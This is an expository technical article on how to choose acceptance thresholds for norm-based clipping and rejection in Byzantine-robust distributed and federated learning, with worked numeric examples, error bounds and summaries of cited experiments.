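# Choosing acceptance thresholds in norm-based robust aggregation for distributed learning

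## What is an acceptance threshold in distributed training?

In distributed machine learning, many computers train one model together by exchanging proposed changes to it. Some of those computers may be broken or belong to people who want the training to fail. An acceptance threshold limits how far a proposed change may lie from a reference point before the system rejects or shrinks it. The test takes a line or two of code, but choosing the threshold is harder because nobody knows in advance how large an honest change should be, and honest changes also differ from one another.

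### One round of training

A model can be treated as a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameter vector w. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so a machine usually estimates it from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch.

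Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, set out the standard loop for n machines, or workers. At round t a server sends the current parameters wₜ to every worker. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data and sends it back. The server combines the n vectors into a single vector R and sets

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηR,

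where η is the step size. In ordinary training R is the plain average of the gradients.

In federated learning, the workers are typically phones or hospitals that don't share their data, and a worker may take several steps before reporting the total change, as *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) describes. Some networks have no server, and each worker combines what its neighbours send. An "update" is anything a worker submits, whether a single gradient or the sum of many steps.

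### What one bad worker can do to an average

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The name comes from a computer science puzzle about generals who cannot trust each other's messages. The term covers accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels alongside coordinated attacks.

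Hardware faults are a practical concern in large training runs. Silent data corruption happens when a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during a 54-day stretch of pre-training to silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that such faults sometimes behave like harmless numerical noise and sometimes corrupt gradients badly enough to make the loss spike or the training diverge.

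In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet without a whitelist, so anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave freely. Theorists generally assume that up to f of the n workers in such a system, a fraction δ = f/n, are adversaries who know the aggregation rule, see every honest gradient and collude.

A plain average has no defence against even one of them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give a two-line proof. If the Byzantine worker wants the average to equal some vector U, it sends

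gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁),

and the honest gradients cancel. Suppose nine honest workers all send (1, 0) and the tenth wants the result to be (−5, 0). It sends (−59, 0). The ten vectors then average to exactly (−5, 0), and the model moves away from the solution five times as fast as the honest workers were moving towards it. The same trick works on any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights.

This attack is conspicuous, though, because one vector is 59 times as long as the others. If the server shrinks every vector to a length of at most τ before averaging, the Byzantine workers together contribute at most δτ to the result. With τ = 2, the tenth worker can move the average from (1, 0) no further than (0.7, 0).

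### The four choices

The usual measure of a vector's length is the Euclidean norm, written ‖v‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference.

Every rule in this family compares ‖gᵢ − r‖, the distance between an update gᵢ and a reference point r, with an acceptance radius τ. The designer chooses r, a scale s for a typical honest distance, and a multiplier θ, called the relative threshold, and sets τ = θs. The designer must also decide what to do with an update that lies beyond the radius.

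Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, sort reference points into those the designer fixes before training and those the system recomputes every round. The simplest fixed reference is the zero vector. RoFL, a federated system they describe, uses it by requiring each worker to prove cryptographically that the norm of its update is below a limit the server sets. Centered clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), uses a recomputed reference, the previous round's aggregate. In a network without a server, the receiver can measure from its own model, as the BALANCE rule in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) does when it takes the distance to a neighbour's model. A server that holds a little clean data can compute an update from that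 data and use it as the reference.

As for the last choice, rejection leaves the offending update out. Clipping pulls it back along a straight line until it sits on the boundary:

clipped gᵢ = r + min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − r‖) · (gᵢ − r).

With the reference point r = 0 and the threshold τ = 2, the update (6, 8) has length 10, and clipping shrinks it to (1.2, 1.6). The clipped update keeps the same direction from r because clipping scales the whole vector, whereas capping each entry separately would change the direction.

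The choice between rejecting and clipping oversized updates may matter little against a well-informed attacker. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) argues that an attacker who knows the limit will always stay within it, so the server receives the same malicious update under either rule. The choice does affect other workers. Rejection removes the influence of a broken machine that sends an enormous garbage update, whereas clipping still lets it contribute an update of length τ. But rejection also discards the whole contribution of an honest worker whose unusual data produces an oversized update, while clipping preserves that update's direction.

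*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) compares norm filtering, which drops the f longest gradients, with norm-cap filtering, which shrinks them to the length of the longest one remaining. It studies convex problems in which all honest losses share one minimum. The bounds depend on μ, the fastest rate at which an honest gradient can change, and γ, the least curvature of the average loss over any n − 2f honest workers. Dropping works if f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ), and shrinking works if f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ − γ/μ). In the ideal case μ = γ, the limits are a third for dropping and a half for shrinking. On the small regression problem tested in the paper, with μ at most 1 and γ at least 0.258, the limits are about 0.170 and 0.178, so both rules tolerate one bad worker in six but not two. The manuscript also omits the proof of the second bound, so this is weak evidence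 for clipping in general.

### Length and distance

A threshold on an update's length is the special case r = 0, and it ignores the update's direction. Suppose three honest workers send the gradients (4, 3), (5, 2) and (3, 4), whose average is (4, 3), and a fourth worker sends the exact reverse of that average, (−4, −3). The four lengths are 5, 5.4, 5 and 5, so any length test that keeps the honest gradients also keeps the fake.

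If we now measure from the previous aggregate, and it happened to be r = (4, 3), the honest gradients are 0, 1.4 and 1.4 away and the reversed one is 10 away.

| Rule | What enters for the fourth worker | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| No test | (−4, −3) | (2, 1.5) |
| Length at most 6, reject or clip | (−4, −3) | (2, 1.5) |
| Distance from r at most 2, clip | (2.4, 1.8) | (3.6, 2.7) |
| Distance from r at most 2, reject | nothing | (4, 3) |

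The reason is visible if one expands the squared distance:

‖g − r‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖r‖² − 2‖g‖‖r‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two vectors. Distance responds to length and to direction at once. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, handle the problem differently. They observe that sign flipping, the attack in the example, preserves every norm, whereas adding random noise inflates the norm, and they conclude that no single statistic detects both. So they pair a test on norms with a separate test on the angle. A distance test can in principle react to both attacks, but only when r has roughly the right length as well as the right direction. Early in training, when the previous aggregate may simply be zero, it is a length test again.

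Even with a perfect reference, the test rejects a reversed gradient only if τ is less than 2‖g‖, the distance between the reversed gradient and the original. If the reversed gradient in the example were only (−0.4, −0.3), with r at (0.4, 0.3), the distance between them would be 1, and the test would accept it because the radius is 2.

A malicious gradient can also pass the test without preventing training from converging. Gupta and Vaidya simulated an attacker that knew the true answer and sent a gradient pointing the wrong way, with the same length as the second-longest honest gradient so that it would pass the filter. The filter dropped the longest honest gradient instead, but training still converged because the four remaining honest gradients together outweighed the fake one, which was no longer than the longest of them.

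### Absolute and relative radii

An absolute radius is a number fixed before training, such as τ = 6. A relative radius is a multiple θ of a scale that the system re-estimates during training, such as the median norm. With θ = 1.2, a median norm of 5 gives τ = 6, and if the median later falls to 0.5, τ falls to 0.6.

Honest updates change size during training. *FLAME* (2021) found that the norms of benign updates shrank in later rounds, so it lowers the clipping bound to match. Settings unrelated to security also affect the scale of updates. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their radius should depend on the variance of the updates, which depends on momentum, the weight each worker gives its past gradients when averaging them with its current one.

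The median norm is a popular scale. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) uses it as the clipping radius, on the grounds that malicious workers cannot control the median while most workers are honest. A malicious minority can still shift the median, but only within the range of honest norms. Lidin and colleagues also scaled contributions relative to the median norm in their 72-billion-parameter run, so that no participant could dominate by submitting a very large one. A validator also scored submissions by how much they reduced the loss on small batches of data.

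### Neighbouring rules without a radius

Several well-known defences have no explicit radius. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n submitted values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, outputs the submitted vector with the smallest summed squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.

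These categories overlap. MultiKrum averages the vectors with the best Krum scores, and Raynal and Troncoso count it among the distance-based rules. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust and report that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum.

### Why honest updates disagree

The acceptance radius must be large enough to accept honest workers' updates, which differ from one another, but small enough to exclude attackers' updates. Honest updates differ for two reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

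Even two workers with identical data compute different gradients, because they draw different examples for their mini-batches. This sampling noise falls in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a batch sixteen times larger cuts it to a quarter.

Heterogeneity comes from the data itself. A hospital that sees mostly children and one that sees mostly the elderly would compute different gradients even if each used every record it had. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, bound the two separately. They write σ² for the mean squared distance between a worker's estimate and its own true gradient, and ζ² for the mean squared distance between the workers' true gradients and their common average. If the noise is independent of everything else, the honest spread ρ around the average gradient is then at most √(σ² + ζ²).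 (Many theorems measure ρ between pairs of honest updates instead, which makes it larger by a factor of about √2.)

Suppose the noise from a single example is 8 and the heterogeneity is 3. Then ρ is about 8.5 with one example per batch, 3.6 with 16, and 3.2 with 64. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the heterogeneity, so ρ never falls below 3, however much computing the workers do.

When workers hold different data, a defence can fail even with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of workers, roughly half holding +1 and the rest −1. The true average is close to 0, yet the median and Krum can each return only +1 or −1. Both rules also did poorly when 20 honest workers were trained to recognise handwritten digits from an imbalanced data set. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.4% for the median and from 98.0% to 89.9% for Krum when the data was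 split unevenly across workers instead of evenly. Plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, as did centered clipping, which has a radius, unlike the median and Krum.

Allouah and colleagues use a finer description, in which the mean squared difference between honest gradients and their average is at most G² + B²‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient of the average honest loss L, and G and B are constants of the problem. The second term shrinks as training approaches a solution, but the first can remain. At the best shared model, the honest gradients average to zero, but individual gradients can still be nonzero because workers have different data.

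No algorithm, whatever its radius, can offer a worst-case guarantee once the Byzantine fraction f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). This breakdown point is 1/2 when B = 0 and 1/3 when B = 1. Below it, the squared gradient norm at the final model can still be as large as G²/4 · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). For 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and B = 1, this is G²/8.

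## What is lost when the threshold is too tight or too loose?

A tight radius makes the server distort honest updates, while a loose one lets Byzantine workers push the result further. Short inequalities bound both errors, and minimizing the sum of these bounds gives the best radius when the spread of the honest updates is known.

### Honest loss against Byzantine influence

Let d be the distance of an honest worker's update from the reference point r, and let ρ² be the average of d² over the honest workers. Then ρ measures the spread of honest updates around r.

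Clipping shortens an honest update by d − τ when d exceeds τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Because (d − 2τ)² is never negative, d − τ is at most d²/(4τ). Averaging this bound over the honest workers shows that clipping moves the honest average by at most ρ²/(4τ).

Rejection loses the whole distance d, while clipping loses only the excess over τ. Rejection happens only when d > τ, in which case d < d²/τ, so the average loss is at most ρ²/τ, four times the bound for clipping.

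Every vector in the average lies within τ of r, so the Byzantine workers together can move the result by at most δτ, as before.

Adding the two errors gives

clipping: ρ²/(4τ) + δτ

rejection: ρ²/τ + δτ.

(There is a small extra term, δ times the distance from r to the honest average, because the server divides by n although only (1 − δ)n workers are honest. It is at most δρ and does not depend on τ, so it has no effect on the best radius, and the figures below leave it out.)

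Each sum is smallest where its two terms are equal. For clipping, that is at τ = ρ/(2√δ), where the total error is at most ρ√δ. For rejection, it is at τ = ρ/√δ, where the total error is at most 2ρ√δ.

If the mean squared distance of the honest workers is ρ², at most a fraction ρ²/d² of them can lie at distance d or beyond. This bound equals δ at d = ρ/√δ. The worst case for both rules is a group of unusual honest workers at exactly this distance, about as large as the Byzantine group, because the server cannot distinguish it from a Byzantine cluster at the same distance.

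Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, minimise the same kind of sum for networks without a server. For one clipping rule, the looser inequality d − τ ≤ d²/τ gives them a radius of ρ/√δ and a squared error of at most 4δρ². With the sharper inequality, their calculation gives a bound of about 1.6δρ² at that radius and δρ² at half that radius. They also obtain δρ² by choosing the radius so that the clipped honest workers carry as much weight as the Byzantine ones. For a rule that drops the longest vectors, they prove a bound of 4δρ², the square of the 2ρ√δ above. Computing either of their clipping radii requires knowing which workers are honest, so the radii serve only as benchmarks.

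### Missing the best radius by a factor of ten

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the table gives each rule's bounds at the rule's best radius, at a tenth of that radius and at ten times that radius.

| Rule | Radius τ | Honest loss, at most | Byzantine influence, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.158 | 1 | 0.016 | 1.02 |
| Clip | 1.58 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| Clip | 15.8 | 0.016 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
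| Reject | 0.316 | 1 | 0.032 | 1.03 |
| Reject | 3.16 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| Reject | 31.6 | 0.032 | 3.16 | 3.19 |

The honest loss in the two tight rows is capped at 1, although the formulas would give 1.58 and 3.16. The cap holds because a rule can remove at most an update's full distance from r, and those distances average at most ρ.

This makes the two mistakes unequal. A clipping radius a hundred times too small still gives a total of about 1, while one a hundred times too large gives about 16, and the total keeps growing in proportion to the radius. As τ approaches zero, the server returns r and discards the information in that round's gradients. The model then stays still if r = 0, but repeats its last step if r is the last aggregate, which may do more harm over many rounds as the reference becomes outdated.

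A loose radius lets Byzantine workers shift the output even when the honest workers agree perfectly. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives an example in which every honest worker sends 0 and every Byzantine worker sends a vector of length τ/2. These vectors are too short to be clipped, so the output moves by δτ/2. (f, κ)-robustness requires the squared error to be at most κ times the variance of the honest inputs. That variance is zero here, so a fixed radius cannot satisfy (f, κ)-robustness for any finite κ.

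There is some practical support for erring on the tight side. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) proposes a clipping method for networks without a server and an adaptive radius that is usually slightly smaller than the theoretical one. According to the paper, this limits Byzantine influence but slightly slows convergence.

However, a tight radius limits only the absolute size of the damage, not its size relative to the honest update. Suppose r = 0 and the radius τ is shorter than every gradient. Clipping then gives every vector length τ, so the server averages only their directions. If the honest directions are so noisy that their average has length 0.2, nine honest workers out of ten contribute 0.18τ, and one Byzantine worker can cancel 0.1τ of it. Raising the step size to make up for the short steps enlarges both contributions by the same factor.

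### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues write centered clipping as an update to a vector v, which by default starts at the previous aggregate:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)(gᵢ − v).

The server can repeat this step within a round, measuring each time from the new v. One pass is the default.

Suppose nine honest workers send (1, 0), a Byzantine worker sends (−59, 0), the estimate v starts at zero and the clipping radius τ is 1.58. The honest vectors are within the radius and contribute 0.9, while the clipped Byzantine vector contributes −0.158, so v moves to (0.742, 0). A second pass moves it to about (0.816, 0). If the radius stays at 1.58, further passes stall near (0.824, 0), where the honest and Byzantine contributions cancel. The proofs avoid this by shrinking the radius as v gets closer to the honest average.

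*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that an infinite radius gives the plain average and that a radius approaching zero returns the starting point. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) instead gives the small-radius limit as the geometric median, the point whose total distance to the submitted vectors is smallest. Both small-radius limits are right, because the result depends on the number of passes. With a fixed number of passes, tiny steps leave v where it was, but if the server repeats them until v stops moving, v settles near the geometric median.

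Karimireddy and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the pairwise spread ρₚ, where ρₚ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. If the updates are independent and identically distributed, this expected squared distance is twice their variance. The spread from r also includes how far r is from the honest mean.

The theorem applies when δ is at most 0.1. After l passes from a starting point v₀, the expected squared distance to the honest average ḡ is at most

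3(9.7δ)ˡ E‖v₀ − ḡ‖² + 4000δρₚ².

The second term is proportional to δρₚ², with the same dependence on δ as in the simple derivation, but the constants are large. At δ = 0.1, each pass shrinks the first term by only 3%, and the second term is 400ρₚ², which allows the aggregate to be 20 pairwise spreads from the truth. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

Their proof contains a better bound for a single pass from a good starting point. If v starts within an expected squared distance B² of the honest mean, then after one pass that distance is at most 8δB² + 22δρₚ². With B = ρₚ, the bound is 0.3ρₚ² at δ = 0.01, an improvement on the starting ρₚ², but at δ = 0.1 it is 3ρₚ², which is worse than leaving v alone. The radius in that proof is also generous. At δ = 0.1 and B = ρₚ it is about 10.5ρₚ, whereas the simple derivation gives 1.9ρₚ.

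Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, give a much tighter analysis. They show that centered clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a classical penalty that grows with the square of the distance up to τ and only linearly beyond it. They state (f, κ)-robustness for every δ below one half, with

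κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

The factor multiplying the honest variance in the squared-error bound is 1 at δ = 0.1, 4 at δ = 0.2, and grows without limit as δ approaches one half. At δ = 0.1 the squared error is therefore at most the honest variance, ρₚ²/2, compared with the earlier bound of 400ρₚ². The corresponding radius, in the notation used here, is τ = ρ√((1 − δ)/δ), with ρ measured from the current v. At δ = 0.1 this radius is 3ρ, about twice the one that minimises the simple bound, and it still depends on the unknown honest variance.

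Comparing these constants requires knowing how "spread" is defined in each case. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the largest distance between an honest message and the honest mean. If 99 honest workers send 0 and one sends 10, the root-mean-square spread around the mean is about 1, the pairwise spread is 1.4, and the largest deviation is 9.9. A radius of "three times the spread" would then be about 3, 4.2 or 30, depending on the definition.

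### Is the radius sensitive in practice?

Karimireddy and colleagues report that final accuracy was very stable when they trained an image classifier on 25 workers with clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000 and with one, three and five clipping passes. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), however, calls the clipping threshold "a very sensitive parameter" and says that the effect of clipping too little is unclear.

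Stable accuracy at loose radii is poor evidence that a loose radius is safe, because the choice of attacks probably explains much of the stability. Wang and colleagues point out that the original work demonstrated centered clipping against attacks, such as reversed gradients, whose vectors were no longer than the honest ones. A radius of 1000 does little harm if no worker sends a vector that long. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, centered clipping broke down under large outliers, especially when the workers' data differed strongly or many workers were Byzantine.

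### The limit for any aggregation rule

A better rule cannot remove this error altogether. Karimireddy and colleagues prove it by constructing two situations that look the same to the server.

In the first case, every worker is honest, and each independently sends ρₚ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is ρₚ√δ/2. In the second case, the honest workers all send 0 and the Byzantine workers imitate the occasional large values from the first case. With 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and ρₚ = 1, the server receives about five values of 3.16 and about 95 zeros in both cases. The correct estimate is 0.158 if the workers sending the large values are honest and 0 if they are Byzantine.

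The squared gap between the two answers is δρₚ²/4. Their theorem states the lower bound as δρₚ², but the proof supports only a smaller constant, since a rule could also output the midpoint of the two answers. The unavoidable squared error is still of order δρₚ², and so is the error of centered clipping. Adding honest workers does not help if the Byzantine fraction stays the same.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives an exact constant for (f, κ)-robustness. Suppose nine of ten workers send 0, one sends 1, and one worker may be Byzantine. If the worker sending 1 is Byzantine, the honest variance is zero and the aggregation rule must return 0. But the Byzantine worker might be one of those sending 0. Then the honest average is 1/9, the honest variance is 8/81, and the squared error of returning 0 is 1/81. So κ must be at least 1/8, and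 in general at least f/(n − 2f).

Tolerating more Byzantine workers than are present raises the lower bound on κ. With ten workers, a rule that tolerates up to three Byzantine workers cannot have κ below 1/2 when only one is Byzantine.

The simple derivation gave a squared error of 0.1ρ² for clipping at δ = 0.1, which looks lower than the limit of 0.125 times the variance when r is the honest average. The two results are consistent because the derivation assumed r and ρ were known, while the limit applies to rules that use only the ten vectors.

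Wang and colleagues also calculate where centered clipping settles when every Byzantine vector lies far out in the same direction and no honest vector gets clipped. With their radius, the squared error is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest variance, which equals the limit just derived, f/(n − 2f). They present this error as a defect of clipping. It is one against far outliers, but any rule must risk an error at least as large in some other situation.

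### Rejection and the centered truncated mean

Rejection handles far outliers better than clipping does. Wang and colleagues consider two equal groups of honest workers, each at distance G from their common average, and start centered clipping at that average. At δ = 0.1 the radius is 3G, so the honest vectors pass unchanged. If the Byzantine vectors are all far out in one direction, clipping shortens each to length 3G, and together they still shift the result by 0.3G. Rejection discards them and stays at the correct average.

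In a simulation with 10 honest points scattered around (0, 0) and 9 Byzantine points near (10, 10), clipping drifted away from the average of the honest points even when it started there, while repeated rejection converged towards it.

Rejection has this advantage over clipping only when the attacker sends vectors beyond the threshold. If the Byzantine workers in the two-group example send vectors at distance 2.9G, both rules accept them and the result moves by 0.29G. Rejection also discards vectors from unusual honest workers, which is why its worst-case bound in the simple derivation is twice that of clipping.

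Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, prove a guarantee for a one-pass rejection rule, which they call the centered truncated mean. The server fixes r and τ before it sees the current updates and returns

r + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − r), summed over the updates with ‖gᵢ − r‖ ≤ τ.

Wang and colleagues repeat this same step. If the honest updates are independent and each has an expected squared distance of at most ρ² from r, the radius τ = ρ/√δ gives an expected squared error of at most 10δρ². This radius also minimises the simple bound for rejection. The constant is 10 instead of 4 partly because their proof also includes the random variation in the honest loss and the small δ‖ḡ − r‖ term.

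At δ = 0.1 the guarantee is just ρ², which a server could achieve by ignoring the workers and returning r. Before the final rounding up, the proof gives a tighter bound of (2/n + 6δ + 4δ²)ρ². For 100 workers at δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.66ρ², so the rule is provably better than returning r, though not by much. For 1,000 workers at δ = 0.01, it is about 0.06ρ².

Otsuka and colleagues needed a rule of this form because their server applies each gradient as it arrives, so it must evaluate vectors one at a time. They also prove that such a rule must use outside information such as r. Suppose a server transforms every vector by the same fixed function and averages the results. If all the workers send a, the average must be a, so the function has to leave every vector unchanged. The server is then taking a plain average, which one Byzantine worker can move anywhere.

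### What the server divides by

The centered truncated mean divides by n, the number of workers, even when it rejects some of their updates. Each rejected update therefore counts as if it were equal to r. An alternative is to divide by m, the number of accepted updates, which is what "average the updates that pass" normally means.

When the test rejects only Byzantine workers, dividing by m is better. With r = 0 and one worker in ten rejected, dividing by m returns the honest average, whereas dividing by n returns a vector 10% too short.

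The trouble starts when the radius is tight enough to reject honest workers. If the test rejects a fraction q of them and accepts every Byzantine update, the Byzantine share of the average is

δ/(δ + (1 − δ)(1 − q)).

For ten workers, one of them Byzantine, the share grows as follows.

| Honest updates rejected | Byzantine weight, dividing by n | Byzantine weight, dividing by m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 10% | 10% |
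| 3 of 9 | 10% | 14% |
| 6 of 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 8 of 9 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 of 9 | 10% | 100% |

With τ = 1, a Byzantine vector on the boundary moves the result by 0.1 in every row if the server divides by n. If the server divides by m, the same vector moves the result by 0.5 once eight honest workers have been rejected. The term δτ in the derivation is therefore not a valid bound when the server divides by m. Tightening the radius can then increase the Byzantine influence, because the Byzantine vector's weight may grow faster than τ shrinks.

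Dividing by n instead of m does not recover the lost honest information. Both versions add up the same accepted vectors, so they move away from r in the same direction, and dividing by m only makes the movement n/m times as long. If that direction is wrong, dividing by n does not correct it. With r = 0 and a fixed step size, however, dividing by n makes the wrong step shorter, which is preferable when the test has rejected nearly all the vectors.

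A server can also limit the Byzantine workers' weight in the average by rejecting a fixed number of updates instead of all those beyond a fixed radius. If it always drops the f furthest updates and averages the other n − f, that weight is never more than f/(n − f). For one Byzantine worker in ten, the limit is 11%, however widely the honest updates are spread.

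## Why does a fixed threshold fail when the gradient scale is unknown?

The best radii so far are all multiples of the honest spread ρ, which the server does not know. A threshold fixed before training, such as τ = 2, does not require ρ, but it voids the standard robustness guarantee and, in some experiments, stops the model from learning. Even so, according to Allouah and colleagues, several well-known robust training methods owed part of their experimental success to this kind of clipping.

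### A guarantee without units

A rule that combines n vectors into one vector R is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible list of n vectors and every group of n − f of them,

‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (the mean of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the group),

where ḡ is the group's average. The inequality must hold for every such group because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest.

A finite κ matters because convergence theorems require it to bound the gradient norm. With the heterogeneity constants G and B from earlier, if the step size is small enough and κB² is below 1, the average squared gradient norm over a long run is at most about κG²/(1 − κB²). With κ = 0.25 and B = 1, this bound is G²/3.

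If the honest vectors are identical, the right-hand side is zero and R must equal them exactly. If every gradient becomes 25 times longer, both sides grow by a factor of 625 and κ stays the same. Gradients can easily grow this much in practice, for example when a programmer sums the loss over a batch of 25 examples instead of averaging it. Dividing the step size by 25 would leave ordinary training unaffected, but a clipping limit of 2 would be 25 times tighter relative to the gradients.

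Some rules work even when the gradient scale is unknown. The trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all satisfy the definition with a κ that depends only on n and f. When one worker in ten is Byzantine, the formulas collected in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* give a κ of about 1.3 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the geometric median and 10.5 for Krum. The theoretical minimum is 0.125.

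### Clipping at a fixed length breaks the guarantee

Suppose the server first clips every gradient to norm at most τ, then aggregates the results with an (f, κ)-robust rule. Allouah and colleagues prove that the combination is not (f, κ′)-robust for any κ′, however robust the second rule is.

Let all n − f honest workers send the same gradient g, with length 2τ. Their variance is zero, so a robust combination would have to return g. Clipping turns each of these gradients into g/2. The second rule then receives n − f identical vectors, and its own robustness forces it to return g/2. The error has length τ, while the guarantee allows none. (If τ = 0, the output is zero whatever the workers send.)

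The Byzantine workers play no part in this argument. Choosing a larger τ doesn't help either, because the same proof works with longer gradients.

A fixed threshold can also be too loose, letting malicious vectors shorter than the threshold pass unclipped and shift the average. Applying a second, robust aggregation rule after clipping would fix this problem, but it cannot fix a threshold that is too tight, because clipping has already removed the information about the vectors' lengths.

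The failure in the proof is fairly mild, because g/2 points in the right direction and the model still improves at half the speed. When honest gradients differ, clipping can also change the direction. Suppose three honest workers send −1, −1 and 5 for a single parameter. Their average is 1, but clipping each gradient to length at most 1 changes it to −1/3, so the model moves the wrong way even without an attacker. This error still satisfies the definition for any κ of at least 2/9, because the three gradients differ so much. A finite κ therefore does not ensure a useful step when the data is very uneven.

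The proof by Allouah and colleagues also shows that if clipping shortens some honest gradients and leaves at least one unchanged, κ rises by at most the ratio of shortened to unchanged gradients. With ten honest workers, κ rises by at most 0.25 if clipping shortens two gradients, 1 if it shortens five, and 9 if it shortens nine. If clipping shortens all ten, no finite κ remains, and a fixed τ cannot rule this out.

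A server that knows a ceiling on the length of honest gradients can avoid the problem by setting τ at or above it. Otsuka and colleagues assume such a ceiling, G, in their convergence proof. They keep the reference point within G of zero and use a radius of 2G, so clipping never alters an honest update. But a ceiling on length is a poor estimate of how much honest gradients typically differ. If the server then averages, Byzantine workers can shift the result by up to 2δG even when the honest gradients are nearly identical. In their experiments, Otsuka and colleagues clip repeated updates from the same worker at length 1, which usually shortens honest gradients too. They leave the analysis of that case to future work.

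### A fixed limit on handwritten digits

Allouah and colleagues tested a fixed threshold by training a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and divided them in order among ten honest workers, so each worker saw mostly one digit. Three more workers were adversaries. The server clipped every submitted vector to length 2, replaced each clipped vector with the average of its nearest neighbours, and took a trimmed mean of the results.

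A limit of 2 worked well against sign flipping, in which the adversaries send the honest average with its sign reversed. Training failed completely with the same limit under label flipping, in which the adversaries relabel each digit d as 9 − d and then compute ordinary gradients.

A second set of runs used 15 workers, three or four of them Byzantine, and limits of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. For each setting, Allouah and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy reached during training under each of five attacks and reported the lowest of the five. Without attackers, accuracy was at least 98.5%.

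With mildly uneven data, clipping limits of 2 and 20 did as well as no clipping. With more uneven data and three Byzantine workers, 2 was the best of the four limits, but its accuracy fell below 50% when a fourth Byzantine worker was added. With the data sorted by digit and three Byzantine workers, a limit of 2 gave only 25% accuracy, and 20 did better. Recomputing the limit every round from the submitted gradients gave 75% accuracy in the same setting.

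Allouah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the honest gradients, which grow longer as attacks damage the model. If so, a fixed limit could create a feedback loop in which the server cuts away more of the honest correction as the model gets worse.

The tested limits are spaced by factors of ten, so a value such as 6 might have done better than any of them. Tuning the limit would still be difficult, because the best value changed with how heterogeneous the data was and how many workers were Byzantine. The server cannot observe either of these, and it cannot tune the limit against an attack it has not yet encountered.

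Dropping the clipping step isn't a general solution either. Without clipping, the trimmed mean and the geometric median both stayed at around 10% accuracy under one attack when the data was sorted by digit and one of the eleven workers was an adversary. That is no better than guessing among ten digits.

### Agnostic aggregation

In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues define what a rule would need to do to cope with an unknown scale. Let ρₚ again be the pairwise spread of the honest updates. An agnostic robust aggregator must achieve

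E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ cδρₚ²

for a fixed constant c and every value of ρₚ, without being told ρₚ. It may know δ. The reason for treating the two differently is that the fraction of Byzantine workers stays the same during training while the spread keeps changing.

Centered clipping fails this test because the server must choose the radius before it knows ρₚ, and any radius it chooses is wrong for some ρₚ. If it knew ρₚ, it could choose a radius of order ρₚ/√δ and achieve the bound. An earlier definition by the same researchers allowed the rule to use ρₚ.

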